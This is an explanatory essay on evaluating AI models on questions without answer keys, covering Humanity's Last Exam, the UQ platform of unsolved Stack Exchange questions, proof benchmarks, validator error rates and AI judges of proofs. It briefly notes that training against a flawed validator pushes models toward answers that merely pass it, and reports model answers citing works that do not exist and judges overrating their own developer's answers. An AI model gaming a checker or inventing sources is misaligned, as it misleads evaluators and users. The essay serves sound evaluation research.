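# Evaluating AI models when the answers are unknown: what community platforms add to expert review

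## What changes when a test has no answer key?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks work like a school exam. The people who write the questions also write the answers, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match theirs. An answer that evaluators accept as correct in advance and use for scoring is usually called ground truth.

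Many questions have no answer key. A mathematician may want a proof of something that no one has proved, and a doctor may want a summary of the evidence on a treatment, which two competent people would write differently. Evaluators then need another way to decide whether an answer is good. They can run an automatic check, or validator, usually a second language model that screens answers for errors without access to ground truth. They can use expert review, where people with training in the field are chosen to judge the answer. Or they can post the answer on an open platform for community review, where anyone, expert or not, can judge it in public, with no fixed end date.

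Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark from early 2025, shows how scoring works when there is an answer key. It has 2,500 public questions. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest need short answers that must match a stored one. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe how a small model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares each answer with the key and allows for differences of format, such as a decimal in place of a fraction. The small model doesn't need to know Biblical Hebrew to mark a question about it, because experts have already done that work. Contributors supply a detailed solution with each question, and reviewers with graduate degrees go over it. After that, scoring another model takes very little work.

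This kind of key covers only the final answer. A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and the exam's guidelines encourage authors to revise a question when that happens, for instance by changing the number of answer choices.

The same comparison can also be used in training. In reinforcement learning, a training program has a model attempt a question many times, assigns each attempt a number called the reward, and adjusts the model to make attempts with a high reward more likely. With an answer key, the program can compute the reward without human help, giving 1 if the answer matches and 0 if it does not. Without a key, the reward has to come from something else. If it comes from a validator with blind spots, training will push the model toward answers that pass the validator, whether or not they are true. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) hope that *UQ*, their Stanford-led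 project that tests models on unsolved questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, will help in "domains without ground-truth reward".

### Three ways to lack a key

People use "questions without ground truth" to describe at least three different situations, and "correct" means something different in each.

An open conjecture is a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or disproved. It has an answer (except in rare cases that the usual axioms cannot settle), but nobody knows it. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, built a benchmark from 68 such statements, all open as of August 2026. Bloom picked them for interest and difficulty from 652 open problems on a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language.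 An answer is correct if Lean accepts the proof, so nobody needs to know the result beforehand. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). The other four systems solved none.

A fixed list also gives a failure rate, which news of AI breakthroughs does not. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes a related approach, testing models on a random sample of conjectures published by human mathematicians.

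Outside mathematics, an unsolved question rarely comes with anything like Lean, an automatic proof checker. "Unsolved" means only that the people who pose the question or keep the list don't know of a correct answer. Someone may have answered it elsewhere without their noticing. An answer to an unsolved question can still be easy to check. For example, some questions in UQ's collection ask for the title of a book from a partial memory of its plot. Nobody on the site has found the book, but the person who asked would probably recognize it at once.

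In the second situation, someone has an answer, but it can't be used as a key. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians began a series of tests called First Proof with ten questions from their own research. They had the answers but kept them encrypted for a short time so that no model could have found them online (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). The answers were proofs, and because a theorem can have many proofs, a model's proof may be correct but look nothing like the author's. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the next round, in June, models' arguments differed from the human ones on three of the ten problems, including one argument that impressed the referees.

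So someone has to read each solution. In that second round, at least two specialists refereed each one, and the organizers used their reports to rate it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The top two ratings counted as a pass. "Correct" therefore means that specialists have read the argument and found at most problems that its author could readily fix. The hidden human proof is still useful because it shows that the problem is solvable and roughly how long a solution needs to be (at most eight pages in that round). In the third round, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported that the best of five systems had solved nine of the ten problems.

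Many research-level questions can have answer keys. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* lists a benchmark called Benchmarks in Leipzig, for which 49 mathematicians contributed 100 research-level questions, each with a unique and well-defined answer. A program can match a number to a key, however hard the number was to find, but it can't do the same for an argument.

A literature summary has no single right answer. Suppose two good researchers each summarize what is known about screen use and children's sleep. One sorts the studies by the children's age and leaves out the weak ones, and the other sorts them by method and keeps the weak ones with a warning, but neither summary is wrong. A reader can still check individual claims, such as whether a cited paper exists and reports the result attributed to it. But a summary in which every sentence is true can be poor if it omits or buries the largest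 trial. A "correct" summary is therefore something like one that has no false claims or serious omissions and is useful to the person who asked, which means correctness depends partly on who asked. HLE avoids this difficulty by prohibiting open-ended questions and subjective interpretations.

The distinction between questions of correctness and questions of preference matters most when judges disagree. If two referees disagree about whether a proof is valid, at least one of them has made a mistake, and more careful reading should reveal which. If two readers disagree about whether a summary is good, both may have understood it fully and wanted different things from it. Collecting more opinions makes sense for the summary because it shows how preferences vary, but it is a poor way to find out whether the proof is valid.

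### Why evaluators are moving away from exams

Exams with answer keys are cheap to run and easy to interpret, but they don't stay hard, which gives evaluators a reason to look elsewhere. By the time HLE appeared, leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge. HLE was supposed to stay hard for longer, and in early 2025 the best score on the full exam was 8%, by OpenAI's o1. Within weeks, as Nie and colleagues note, OpenAI's Deep Research system had reached 26.6%. By mid-2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 52.2%, Claude Opus 4.8 57.9% and Claude Mythos 5 64.5%, all using tools, according to figures R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' own documents.

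Tools account for only a small part of the rise in scores, since the three mid-2026 models still scored 41.4%, 49.8% and 59.0% without them. The way the exam's makers chose the questions probably accounts for some of it. They tried each candidate question on several leading models and kept those the models failed; more than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions for human reviewers. Because the questions were selected for being ones that 2024 models got wrong, early scores were almost bound to be near zero, and later models weren't used in the filtering. The low starting point therefore exaggerates how far the models were from expert knowledge. Even so, a climb from 8% to 59% without tools in about a year and a half is far too large for selection alone to explain.

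Once scores bunch near the top, an exam no longer separates good models from better ones, and mistakes in the answer key (HLE has some) begin to matter as much as mistakes by the models. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests of AI models, dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its composite index in September 2026 because models had saturated it. In October it replaced HLE with a refined version of 1,000 questions and moved 60% of the index to tests whose questions or answers are private. Keeping questions or answers private makes a test harder to game, but models can still get better at it.

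Nie and colleagues argue that a benchmark should be both difficult and realistic, meaning that its questions resemble what people want to know, and that existing benchmarks tend to sacrifice one for the other. Exam writers make questions difficult by contriving them. One HLE question is about how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone near a hummingbird's tail, and another requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. Only a few specialists might need to know such things. Benchmarks built from ordinary users' queries are realistic but not difficult enough, because people mostly ask what is easy to put into words and what others have asked before. Models now score close to the maximum on many of these too, and where anyone can submit, people with a stake in the ranking may try to manipulate it.

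Unsolved questions look like a promising way to test models. They seem realistic because people posted them wanting answers. Nobody has supplied those answers, so a solution would be useful even if no one were ranking models.

The claim that unanswered questions are difficult is weaker. A question can go unanswered because few qualified people saw it, so Nie and colleagues filter their questions by age, views and votes.

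Easy questions can also still reveal weaknesses in AI models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find simple, such as one asking how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer close variants of a question consistently correctly. An ordinary answer key is enough to measure that kind of reliability, but not to test whether a model can discover something nobody knew.

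### How to measure a check that makes mistakes

Without an answer key, evaluators depend on checks that are sometimes wrong, and they need to know how often. In this invented example, models submit 1,000 answers to unsolved questions, 50 of the answers are correct, and a validator sorts them as follows:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
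| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all submitted answers that are correct before any check, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of correct answers that the validator accepts, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. This validator classifies 895 of the 1,000 answers correctly, but most of the answers it accepts are wrong.

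The low base rate is to blame. If 500 of the 1,000 answers had been correct, the same validator, still accepting 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, would have accepted 400 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, for a precision of 89%. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false acceptance rate × (1 − base rate))

where the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the check lets through. Hard unsolved questions have low base rates almost by definition. On FrontierMath Erdős, five systems faced 68 problems each and solved two between them, or two out of 340. At that rate, fewer than one in twenty of the answers that the invented validator accepted would be correct. Lean spares Adamczewski and Bloom this problem, but most fields have no equivalent.

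Filling in the table requires ground truth. Without it, evaluators see only the bottom row, which shows that 135 answers were accepted and 865 rejected. Experts can work out the precision by reading the 135 accepted answers. To work out the recall, they would also have to read the rejected answers, or a good sample of them, which is the work a validator is meant to save.

Provenance is the record of where a question, answer or verdict came from and how it was produced. Reproducibility is whether someone else can follow that record, run the evaluation again and get a compatible result.

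## How does a platform for unsolved questions work?

UQ, which a Stanford-led team released in August 2025, has three parts: a list of 500 unsolved questions, a set of validators that screen models' answers, and a public website where people review the answers that pass. The questions come from Stack Exchange, where users vote on questions and answers, and the person who asked can accept an answer.

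### From three million questions to 500

Nie and colleagues picked 80 Stack Exchange sites and collected their unanswered questions, about 3 million. Simple rules removed 99% of them, leaving 33,916. A question had to be at least two years old and have no answers, accepted or not. It also had to meet minimums of 200 to 2,000 views and 5 to 75 net upvotes, depending on how busy its site was, and rank in the top 10% of that site's unanswered questions by votes. The rules excluded questions with more than 5,000 views per vote, which tend to be generic or badly posed, and questions with images, "why" in the title, or tags such as "homework" and "advice".

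Language models did the next round. OpenAI's GPT-4o tried to answer each question. Then o4-mini, an OpenAI model built for longer reasoning, looked at the question and the attempt together and judged them on five criteria, three times each:

| Criterion | What o4-mini judged | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined | Whether the question is clear and fully specified | Yes, all three times |
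| Approachable | Whether it is logically sound and solvable in principle | Yes, all three times |
| Objective | Whether the true answer is objective and verifiable | Yes, all three times |
| Difficult for a model | The chance that GPT-4o's answer is correct | Average of 40% or less |
| Difficult for people | The chance that experts in the field could solve it | Average of 70% or less |

This round cut the list to 7,685 questions. The average estimated chance that GPT-4o had answered correctly fell from 51.2% to 14.1%, and the estimated chance that experts could solve the question fell from 77.8% to 32.2%. Some of that drop is automatic, because the filter removes every question with a high estimate. The estimates also came from o4-mini and couldn't be checked, because there was no answer key. GPT-4o was not among the strongest models of 2025, so a better model might have correctly answered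 questions that it got wrong.

People chose the final 500 questions. They could see each question's votes and views and three stronger models' attempts to answer it, and they took an obviously invented answer as a sign that the question was hard. For nine busy sites, though, the team selected questions mostly by votes. It took the top 200 from MathOverflow (a site for research mathematicians), the top 90 from the more general Mathematics site, 40 from Theoretical Computer Science, 35 from Science Fiction & Fantasy, and smaller numbers from five others. Those selections make up 414 of the 500.

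Votes are a reasonable sign that people care about a question, but weaker evidence that it is hard. Nie and colleagues accept that their filters may have let through some questions that merely lacked attention. A model that can search the web might settle some of them quickly. The filters can also miss existing solutions, because Stack Exchange users sometimes leave a solution in a comment and the model filters read only a question's title, text and site name. A solution may also be on another site. UQ's page for a 2014 question about connected sets, which has 632 votes, shows that the person who asked it on Mathematics also posted it on MathOverflow, so an answer could appear on one site while the other still had none.

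Other collections of open problems have the same weakness. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests models on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Mathematicians proposed these conjectures and volunteer editors approved them, but the paper acknowledges that most have probably received little attention.

The selection also tilted the list heavily toward mathematics. Of the 500 questions, 395 are in Stack Exchange's science category, and 349 come from just three sites: MathOverflow, Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science. Biology, economics and medicine have one question each. Nie and colleagues list this among UQ's limitations and attribute it both to what people ask on Stack Exchange and to their own filters. Their counts suggest that the language models had a lot to do with it:

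| Stage | Questions | Science | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the rules | 33,916 | 63% | 27% |
| After the language models | 7,685 | 80% | 2% |
| Final list | 500 | 79% | 10% |

Technology questions fell from 8,994 to 152 in a single step, perhaps because o4-mini judged that GPT-4o or human experts could answer many of the programming questions. As a result, a model's score on UQ is much better evidence of its ability in mathematics and theoretical computer science than of its ability to answer unsolved questions in general.

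### What happens to an answer

To enter a model, a developer submits its answer to a question, the names of the organization and the system, the base model if there is one, and the full prompt, so that others can try to reproduce the answer. UQ's validator then uses a language model to run several rounds of checks and accepts or rejects the answer. The result appears beside the answer.

People can then review the answer. They rate how correct it is and how confident they are in that judgment, much as reviewers of academic papers do, and the site displays their reviews publicly. Users can also comment on the quality of the question, and developers can add reviews written by their own models. Nie and colleagues don't say how many reviews an answer needs, or what happens when two reviewers disagree.

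UQ labels each answer that passes screening "Verified", "Failed Human Verification" or "Needs Human Verification". Its page for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 shows all three labels, including "Verified" for an answer about random matrices. When people verify an answer as correct, the UQ team marks the question as resolved and credits the model. The team also checks Stack Exchange from time to time to see whether the person who asked the question has accepted an answer there. UQ ranks models by the number of resolved questions credited to them, regardless of how many of the 500 questions they attempted.

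Resolved questions stay on the list until a new version is released. Nie and colleagues suggest releasing one when qualified experts have confirmed that at least 100 of the 500 questions (20%) are solved. Using the same questions until then keeps results from different months comparable.

The team would also like to send verified answers back to the people who wanted them, but many of the original sites restrict AI-generated content. When Nie and colleagues reviewed the rules in 2025, Mathematics, Stack Overflow and Science Fiction & Fantasy banned it, and MathOverflow warned that moderators would probably delete AI-generated mathematics. About 360 of the 500 questions come from those four sites. Others, including Physics, History and the statistics site Cross Validated, allowed AI-generated answers if users labeled them properly. Nie and colleagues describe UQ as a mirror of Stack Exchange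 built for AI. For most of its questions, askers can use UQ to see and judge model answers that the original site would not allow.

### Does evaluation have to be continuous and open?

With unsolved questions, Nie and colleagues argue, evaluation becomes "a continuous, community-based effort", and that requires an open platform. Their reasons are scattered through the paper, but they amount to five premises:

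1. Verdicts arrive late and one at a time, so the evaluation has no natural end.
2. The people who can judge the answers are spread over many fields and institutions.
3. A solved question is no longer a test of discovery, so someone has to replace it.
4. New models keep appearing, and someone has to enter them and check their answers.
5. Reviewers' verdicts help developers improve the validators, which in turn saves reviewers time.

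All five premises could be true and the conclusion could still be false, because an organization might hire a panel of experts to do the same work. Whether a panel would be enough depends on which premise the argument relies on.

Answers to unsolved questions can be checked quickly. FrontierMath Erdős and OEIS Open both use Lean to check proofs, so no proof has to wait for a reviewer. Referees can also be quick. In First Proof's second round, Abouzaid and colleagues ran the models from May 28 to June 1, 2026, and the grading took place from June 4 to 8. Much of the delay on UQ comes from relying on volunteers, but some of it would remain even with a generous budget. For example, one of UQ's *All Questions* entries asks for the name of a specification language that IBM used internally in the 1980s. If a model proposes a name, confirming it may have to wait until someone who worked there, or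 who has the right manual, comes across the page.

That example also supports the premise that expertise is scattered, as does UQ's own checking. Nie and colleagues thank 24 Stack Exchange users for helping to verify answers to questions those users had asked. Assembling this group in advance would have been difficult because nobody knew which questions would produce plausible answers. But the team had invited askers to take part, so their help is better evidence for contacting the right people than for opening the platform to anyone. Nie and colleagues expect the early visitors to be AI hobbyists and researchers more often than specialists in the questions' fields.

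Projects that use appointed experts often avoid the problem of finding reviewers by choosing questions that suit the experts they have. *QED* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents that work together on open mathematical problems. Its automatic verifier accepted 17 proofs, and specialists collaborating with the project reviewed the proofs in their own fields and accepted all of them. They also commented on the value of the solutions, comparing some to work in particular journals. This is a good result for a small panel, but the project already had its specialists when the answers arrived, whereas UQ chose its questions largely by public interest and then had to find reviewers.

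Paying contributors can also make answers easier to check. A call for open problems on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown offers contributors a paid contract to supply a problem and a computer program that checks proposed solutions. The program must run on an ordinary laptop in under an hour. Once it is written, checking another model's answer requires no specialist, but this works only for certain problems. A program can test whether a proposed object has the required properties, but it can't determine whether a novel is the one a science fiction reader remembers from childhood.

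Solved questions need to be replaced, and *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) shows how fast a list can run out. After the first stage of testing, all the models had failed on 41 of its 100 questions. After the second stage 16 remained unsolved, after the third 2, and after the fourth 1. These questions had known answers, so the pace is weak evidence of how quickly models solve open problems. In one respect, the need for replacement is greater with unsolved questions. *OEIS Open* points out that a solution can't leak into a model's training data until someone has found it. Once the solution is public, a later model may have read it.

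UQ does not currently need the public to supply replacements. Thousands of people have already written the more than 7,000 candidate questions that passed the automatic filters, enough for the team to refresh the list for years. Users can still ask the team to consider another Stack Exchange question.

Unsolved questions differ from exams most clearly when a new model is added. An exam's answer key makes the thousandth model almost as easy to score as the second. On UQ, a new model can produce dozens of plausible answers that no reviewer has seen, and a verdict on one model's proof may not help reviewers judge a different proof from another model. The same model may also need to be tested more than once, because an evaluation that closes after one try would miss some of what it can do. Adamczewski and Bloom tried some of their 68 conjectures again after the main test, and by the end models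 had solved five. Two of the five were solved in only one of three attempts.

A panel can handle this if someone keeps paying it. With two referees per answer, as in First Proof, reviewing just the 75 answers from OpenAI's o3-pro that passed UQ's screening would have taken 150 reports. A developer could pay for the reports on its own model, but the organizers would then have to keep it from influencing the choice of referees.

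The last premise, that feedback improves validators, has some support from outside UQ. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a validator that developers trained on problems, attempted solutions and labeled errors. They compared its performance before and after training, allowing it to reject at most 5% of correct solutions each time. The share of wrong solutions it caught rose from 70.4% to 89.6% on Putnam100 and from 58.0% to 62.3% on a set built from First Proof problems, but fell from 84.7% to 83.2% on a third set. So training on expert feedback can help, but the gain may be small or absent on a new kind of problem. UQ's ratings are also less detailed than this training data, because a rating for correctness doesn't show where the error is. A panel's written reports might be more useful.

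The premises make a good case that reviewing has to continue, but a weaker one that it has to be open to everyone. Openness matters most when organizers can't tell beforehand who will recognize a correct answer, as with the IBM question. For a list of combinatorics problems, an organizer with money and contacts in the field could probably get verdicts sooner by hiring referees.

### Ten solved questions

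Nie and colleagues ran eight models on all 500 questions. They tried to find experts in the relevant field, or the people who had asked the questions, to check the answers that passed screening.

| Model | Answers that passed screening | Checked by people | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
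| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 193 | 106 | 11 |

Answers from several models sometimes passed screening for the same question, so the totals are lower when counted by question. Answers to 144 questions passed screening, people checked answers to 91 of them, and 10 questions had a correct answer. Six of the ten were in mathematics, and the others came from the physics, statistics, programming and retrocomputing sites.

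Most of the checked answers were wrong, and a common fault was citing a work that doesn't exist. UQ also has a "diamond" subset of 25 questions that drew especially high engagement. Four answers to those questions passed screening. Experts checked three of them, and none was correct.

People also solved two of the 500 questions. The UQ team solved one while studying the list, and a Stack Exchange user solved the other. Nie and colleagues suggest starting the leaderboard with a human score of 2 out of 500, but this isn't a fair comparison with the models because nobody had asked a group of people to work through the whole list.

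Reviewers confirmed solutions to 10 of the 91 questions with screened answers (11%), but the true share solved may be higher. Nie and colleagues warn that the checked sample leans toward wrong answers, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. A reviewer can reject a historical answer on finding that its main source does not exist, or a ten-step proof on finding one false step, but has to follow all ten steps to approve the proof. When reviewers have little time, correct answers are therefore more likely than wrong ones to stay in the queue.

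To see how large the effect could be, suppose that 30 of the 144 questions had a correct answer and the other 114 had only wrong ones. If reviewers reached a verdict on 10 of the 30 and 81 of the 114, they would have checked 91 questions and found 10 solved, as Nie and colleagues did. But the true share would be 21%, about twice the 11% in the checked sample. From the published figures alone, the share solved could be anywhere from 7%, if every answer to the 53 unchecked questions was wrong, to 44%, if all 53 had a correct answer.

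The count of ten could also be too low because reviewers only looked at answers that had passed screening, so any correct answer that the validator rejected is missing from the total. There are too few correct answers, and the checking was too uneven, to rank the models with much confidence. The leaderboard puts o3-pro first with four correct answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro second with three, but people had checked 46 of o3-pro's answers and only 10 of Gemini's. By the share of checked answers that were correct, Gemini leads with 30% against 9%. Nie and colleagues expected the early rankings to be uninformative until models solved more questions.

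### The record since 2025

The number of solved questions had not grown by June 2026, when the leaderboard on UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page listed nine models and ten solved questions. The models that remained from the original paper each had the same number of verified answers as before. GPT-4o was no longer listed. The two new models were GPT-5, from OpenAI, and K2-Think, from a university institute in Abu Dhabi. None of K2-Think's answers had passed screening.

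The leaderboard had no entry for newer models that were already being used in other mathematics tests. First Proof had just tested GPT-5.5 Pro, and the Leipzig group had tested Claude Opus 4.7. In May 2026 the list of questions still had 500 entries, the most recent from June 2023. The site's only news item was the paper's release in August 2025. An August 2026 page on o3-pro's results in technology showed no solved questions, as the leaderboard had in June.

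Many answers were still waiting for the community to verify them in June 2026. On UQ's page for Gemini 2.5 Pro, answers dated August 1, 2025 still had the label "Needs Human Verification". They included a proposed reply to a question about powdered water and graphite, and an analysis of a game in which players take turns removing points from a graph. Both had passed the automatic screen ten months earlier.

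GPT-5 had 88 answers pass screening, more than any other model, but none had been verified. UQ's page for the model reads "0 questions solved". A question counts as solved only after someone has confirmed an answer, so an answer that nobody has reviewed counts the same as one that a specialist has rejected. The leaderboard shows each model's verified answers out of 500, but not how many answers people have checked.

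A rough calculation suggests that some of the 88 are probably correct. Among the earlier models' answers, people found 11 of the 106 they checked to be correct, or about 10%. At that rate, GPT-5 would have about nine correct answers. If each answer had the same chance and they were independent of one another, the probability that all 88 were wrong would be less than one in 10,000:

(1 − 11/106)^88 ≈ 0.00007

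Neither assumption is quite right. GPT-5's answers may be better or worse than the earlier models', and a model that misunderstands one area may fail on several related questions. But the 10% comes from a sample that leans toward wrong answers, so the true rate for the earlier models was probably higher. Given this calculation, the lack of verified answers is a poor reason to believe that none are correct, though the calculation can't identify any that are.

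The ranking doesn't show this difference. GPT-5 ranked sixth, below o3, which had half as many answers pass screening but had one confirmed by a person. If a specialist approved two of GPT-5's pending answers, GPT-5 would pass o3 and DeepSeek R1 and tie with o4-mini, without any change to the model or its answers.

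## How much can automatic checks do before a person looks?

UQ's automatic screen passed 88 of GPT-5's answers, but how much that means depends on how often the screen makes mistakes. Nie and colleagues couldn't measure this on UQ's own questions, which have no answer key, so they tested their validators on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The validators judged answers without access to HLE's answer key, and the team then checked the verdicts against it.

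### Is checking easier than solving?

UQ's validators are based on the hypothesis that checking an answer is easier than finding it. This is clearly true for some problems, such as factoring, where finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take a computer years but multiplying them to check takes an instant. It is less obvious for a question about medieval history, where checking a claim may require finding the same sources needed to answer the question.

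Nie and colleagues had several models answer 500 questions from HLE, none of them multiple-choice, and then judge each other's answers. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly, but 65% of its judgments were right. Across three OpenAI models of increasing strength, accuracy in judging improved faster than accuracy in answering, although the trend became noisier when the team added two more models.

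The two percentages are hard to compare. Random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no verdicts right but almost no open-ended questions. Because most of the answers were wrong, a validator that rejected every answer would also have scored well above 65%.

A better test is whether a model accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. These figures, worked out from the paper's published rates, show what happened when the team simply asked each model whether an answer was correct:

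| Validator | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 97% | 87% |
| o3 | 78% | 45% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could hardly tell the two apart, while o3 could to some extent. So the hypothesis holds for the strongest of these models, but the advantage is modest. Skill at answering also doesn't guarantee skill at judging. o3 was a better judge than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when asked plainly, even though Gemini had answered more of the questions correctly.

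### Nine approvals

To get more out of the same models, Nie and colleagues put each answer through three checks in turn:

1. The model reads the answer, infers what question it responds to, and compares that with the real question. This can expose an answer that has drifted off the subject.
2. It looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. It judges whether the answer is accurate and complete.

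The validator runs each of its three checks three times, and an answer moves on only if all nine verdicts are favorable. The team chose this strict rule because wrong answers to hard questions often look convincing, and each one that gets through takes up a reviewer's time.

Requiring all nine verdicts to be favorable also rejects some correct answers. If each verdict on a correct answer had an independent 90% chance of being favorable, only 39% of correct answers would pass.

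The best result came from having both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro run the three checks and accepting an answer only if both approved it. The paper reports 85.4% accuracy, 40% precision and 24.62% recall on 500 answers to HLE questions. Those percentages correspond to the following counts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 411 | 435 |
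| Total | 40 | 460 | 500 |

The validator raised the share of correct answers from 13% before the check to 40% among those it accepted. But it rejected three quarters of the correct answers, and its accuracy of 85.4% was lower than the 87% it would have scored by rejecting everything. Accuracy is a poor measure here because it gives equal weight to a missed solution and a correctly rejected mistake, and there are far more mistakes.

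The screen still saves reviewers a lot of work. To find 16 correct answers, they would need to read about 123 unscreened answers in random order, but only 40 after screening. However, the screen also rejects 49 correct answers, which nobody then reads. This hardly matters on an exam, where the answers are already known, but a rejected answer to an unsolved question might be the only solution anyone has produced.

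UQ itself uses a cheaper version with o3 alone. Its published rates, 31% precision and 34% recall, correspond to 71 accepted answers, 22 of them correct. Increasing the number of rounds to five lowered both precision (to 26%) and recall (to 25%), because the longer version lost proportionally more correct answers than wrong ones. Operators have no setting that reliably raises precision in exchange for a predictable loss of recall.

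### Why a pass rate makes a poor ranking

Of the 40 answers that the best validator accepted, 24 were wrong, so a leaderboard based on the number of accepted answers would mostly count mistakes. The mistakes also didn't affect all models equally, so the ranking depended on the validator. When Nie and colleagues ranked five models with six validators, four of the five came first under at least one validator. The ranking from the o3 pipeline matched the true order, but confirming that required the answer key. The team concluded that validators alone shouldn't decide a leaderboard, so UQ ranks models by answers that people have confirmed.

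Bias is one problem with using models to check answers. Gemini overrated its own answers, OpenAI's reasoning models overrated one another's, and Claude overrated every model's. The o3 pipeline removed most of this bias on HLE, but UQ's later results leave some doubt. Among the answers that the pipeline accepted and people checked, 7 of 85 from OpenAI's models were correct (8%), compared with 4 of 21 from other developers' models (19%). This pattern would be expected if o3 still overrated answers from OpenAI's models. However, changing two verdicts could have nearly erased the gap, and reviewers didn't choose the answers at random.

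The error rates measured on HLE also don't apply exactly to unsolved questions. On HLE, the o3 pipeline accepted about 14% of all answers and about 11% of wrong ones. On UQ, it accepted only 5% of the answers from the four models that took part in both tests. Even if all the UQ answers from those models were wrong, the validator accepted wrong answers less than half as often as it did on HLE. Nie and colleagues found similar accuracy on 30 Stack Exchange questions with known answers, but that is too few to reliably estimate the precision of a check that accepts so few answers. Of the UQ answers that people have checked, about 10% were correct, well below the 31% precision on HLE.

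The team also compared the validator with human reviewers on 25 of UQ's questions, 20 of them in mathematics. Four models answered each question. The reviewers and the validator both rejected every answer from three of the models. Of Gemini's 25 answers, the validator accepted three and the reviewers accepted one. They agreed on 92% of Gemini's answers, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.47, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only one answer in the whole comparison was correct, so the results are good evidence of how well the validator rejects bad answers but almost no evidence of how well it recognizes good ones.

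The validator missed invented citations because its models did not search the web. Without searching, a model can't easily distinguish a made-up article with a plausible title and author from a real one. A program that looked up each reference could catch many of these fakes before anyone considered the argument.

### Are newer models better judges?

UQ's tests used models from 2025, and later ones are stronger. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer or comparable models as judges of university-level proofs. Five models attempted 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses, and 48 people with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading their proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark.

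An AI judge can pass about the same share of proofs as human graders and still make many errors, because wrongly passed and wrongly rejected proofs partly cancel out in the total. The human graders passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to that rate, at 72.2%, but it passed 39.6% of the proofs the humans had failed and rejected 12.3% of those they had passed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge, passed 74.1% of all the proofs and 38% of those the humans had failed. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the proofs the humans had failed.

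These rates imply that GPT-5.2 Pro accepted about 91% of sound proofs and that about 83% of the proofs it accepted were sound. That would be useful for marking coursework, where most solutions are right. If only 5% of the proofs were sound, the same error rates would mean that 11% of the accepted proofs were sound.

One algebra problem asked for a proof that a certain kind of function leaves every rational number unchanged. The model's proof assumed this at the key step. The human expert gave it half marks because the argument was circular, but all seven model judges missed the circularity. Another proof relied on a false bound, and the judges marked it down mainly because it broke off before the end. The judges seem to be better at detecting missing steps than errors in the steps that are there.

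More detailed instructions made little difference. Gonzalez and colleagues gave the judges two grading guides for each problem, one based on what an expert would accept and a stricter one based on what a course would require. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.69 with the first guide and 0.67 with the second. The judges' errors also varied by field. They tended to be too generous in combinatorics, and some were harsher than the experts in complex analysis, where specialists accept standard steps that aren't written out.

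Judging is much easier with a correct solution for comparison. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) used 1,000 attempts at Olympiad problems, each paired with a reference solution and an expert's grade. A judge given the reference solution didn't need to be a strong model to mark attempts as pass or fail. An unsolved question has no reference solution, so the judge has to determine whether each step is true without one.

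Human graders disagree too. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) cites about 90.4% agreement between graders in competitions with pass-or-fail grading. A model that disagrees with one grader 10% of the time may therefore do as well as a second human grader.

### Checking a proof one block at a time

A long proof is hard to judge in one reading, partly because an error may lie in the connection between two distant passages. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each proof as short blocks in ordinary language. Each block stated what it assumed, what it concluded and why. A model then checked each block separately, taking as given the results that block relied on, and a final step decided which reported problems mattered.

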